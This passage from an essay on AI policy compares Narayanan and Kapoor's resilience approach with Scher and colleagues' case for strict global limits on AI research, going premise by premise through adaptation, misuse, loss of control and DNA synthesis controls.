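Advocates of strict global limits and advocates of resilience agree on more of the six premises than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat nonproliferation, which is close to premise 1. They also accept most of premise 5, that some people would misuse AI and that keeping a capability scarce would take increasingly draconian enforcement, but they treat this as a reason to give up on scarcity. Scher and colleagues conclude from the same difficulty that governments should restrict research before anyone makes the breakthrough.

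The main disagreement is over premise 4, that adaptation would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect better software, checks on materials and rehearsed recovery plans to keep the harm tolerable if governments invest in them. Scher and colleagues expect AI to reach a point where no preparation would be enough. Much of this disagreement depends on premise 2, since it is easier to adapt in time when defence takes few resources. The disagreement about premise 6 largely follows from the one about premise 4, because someone who thinks preparation will fail has more reason to accept a dangerous regime.

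The two camps also focus on different threats. Scher and colleagues worry most about superintelligence, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk and compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could likewise establish whether the risk from AI is real. But studying superintelligence could be more dangerous than tracking an asteroid, because the most informative experiment might involve building it.

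The disagreement is easier to manage for misuse, because one can consider each threat separately. Someone could reasonably reject premise 4 for most hacking but accept it for an engineered plague. That person would have a strong reason to support tight control of DNA synthesis in every country, but a much weaker reason to support control of every computer.
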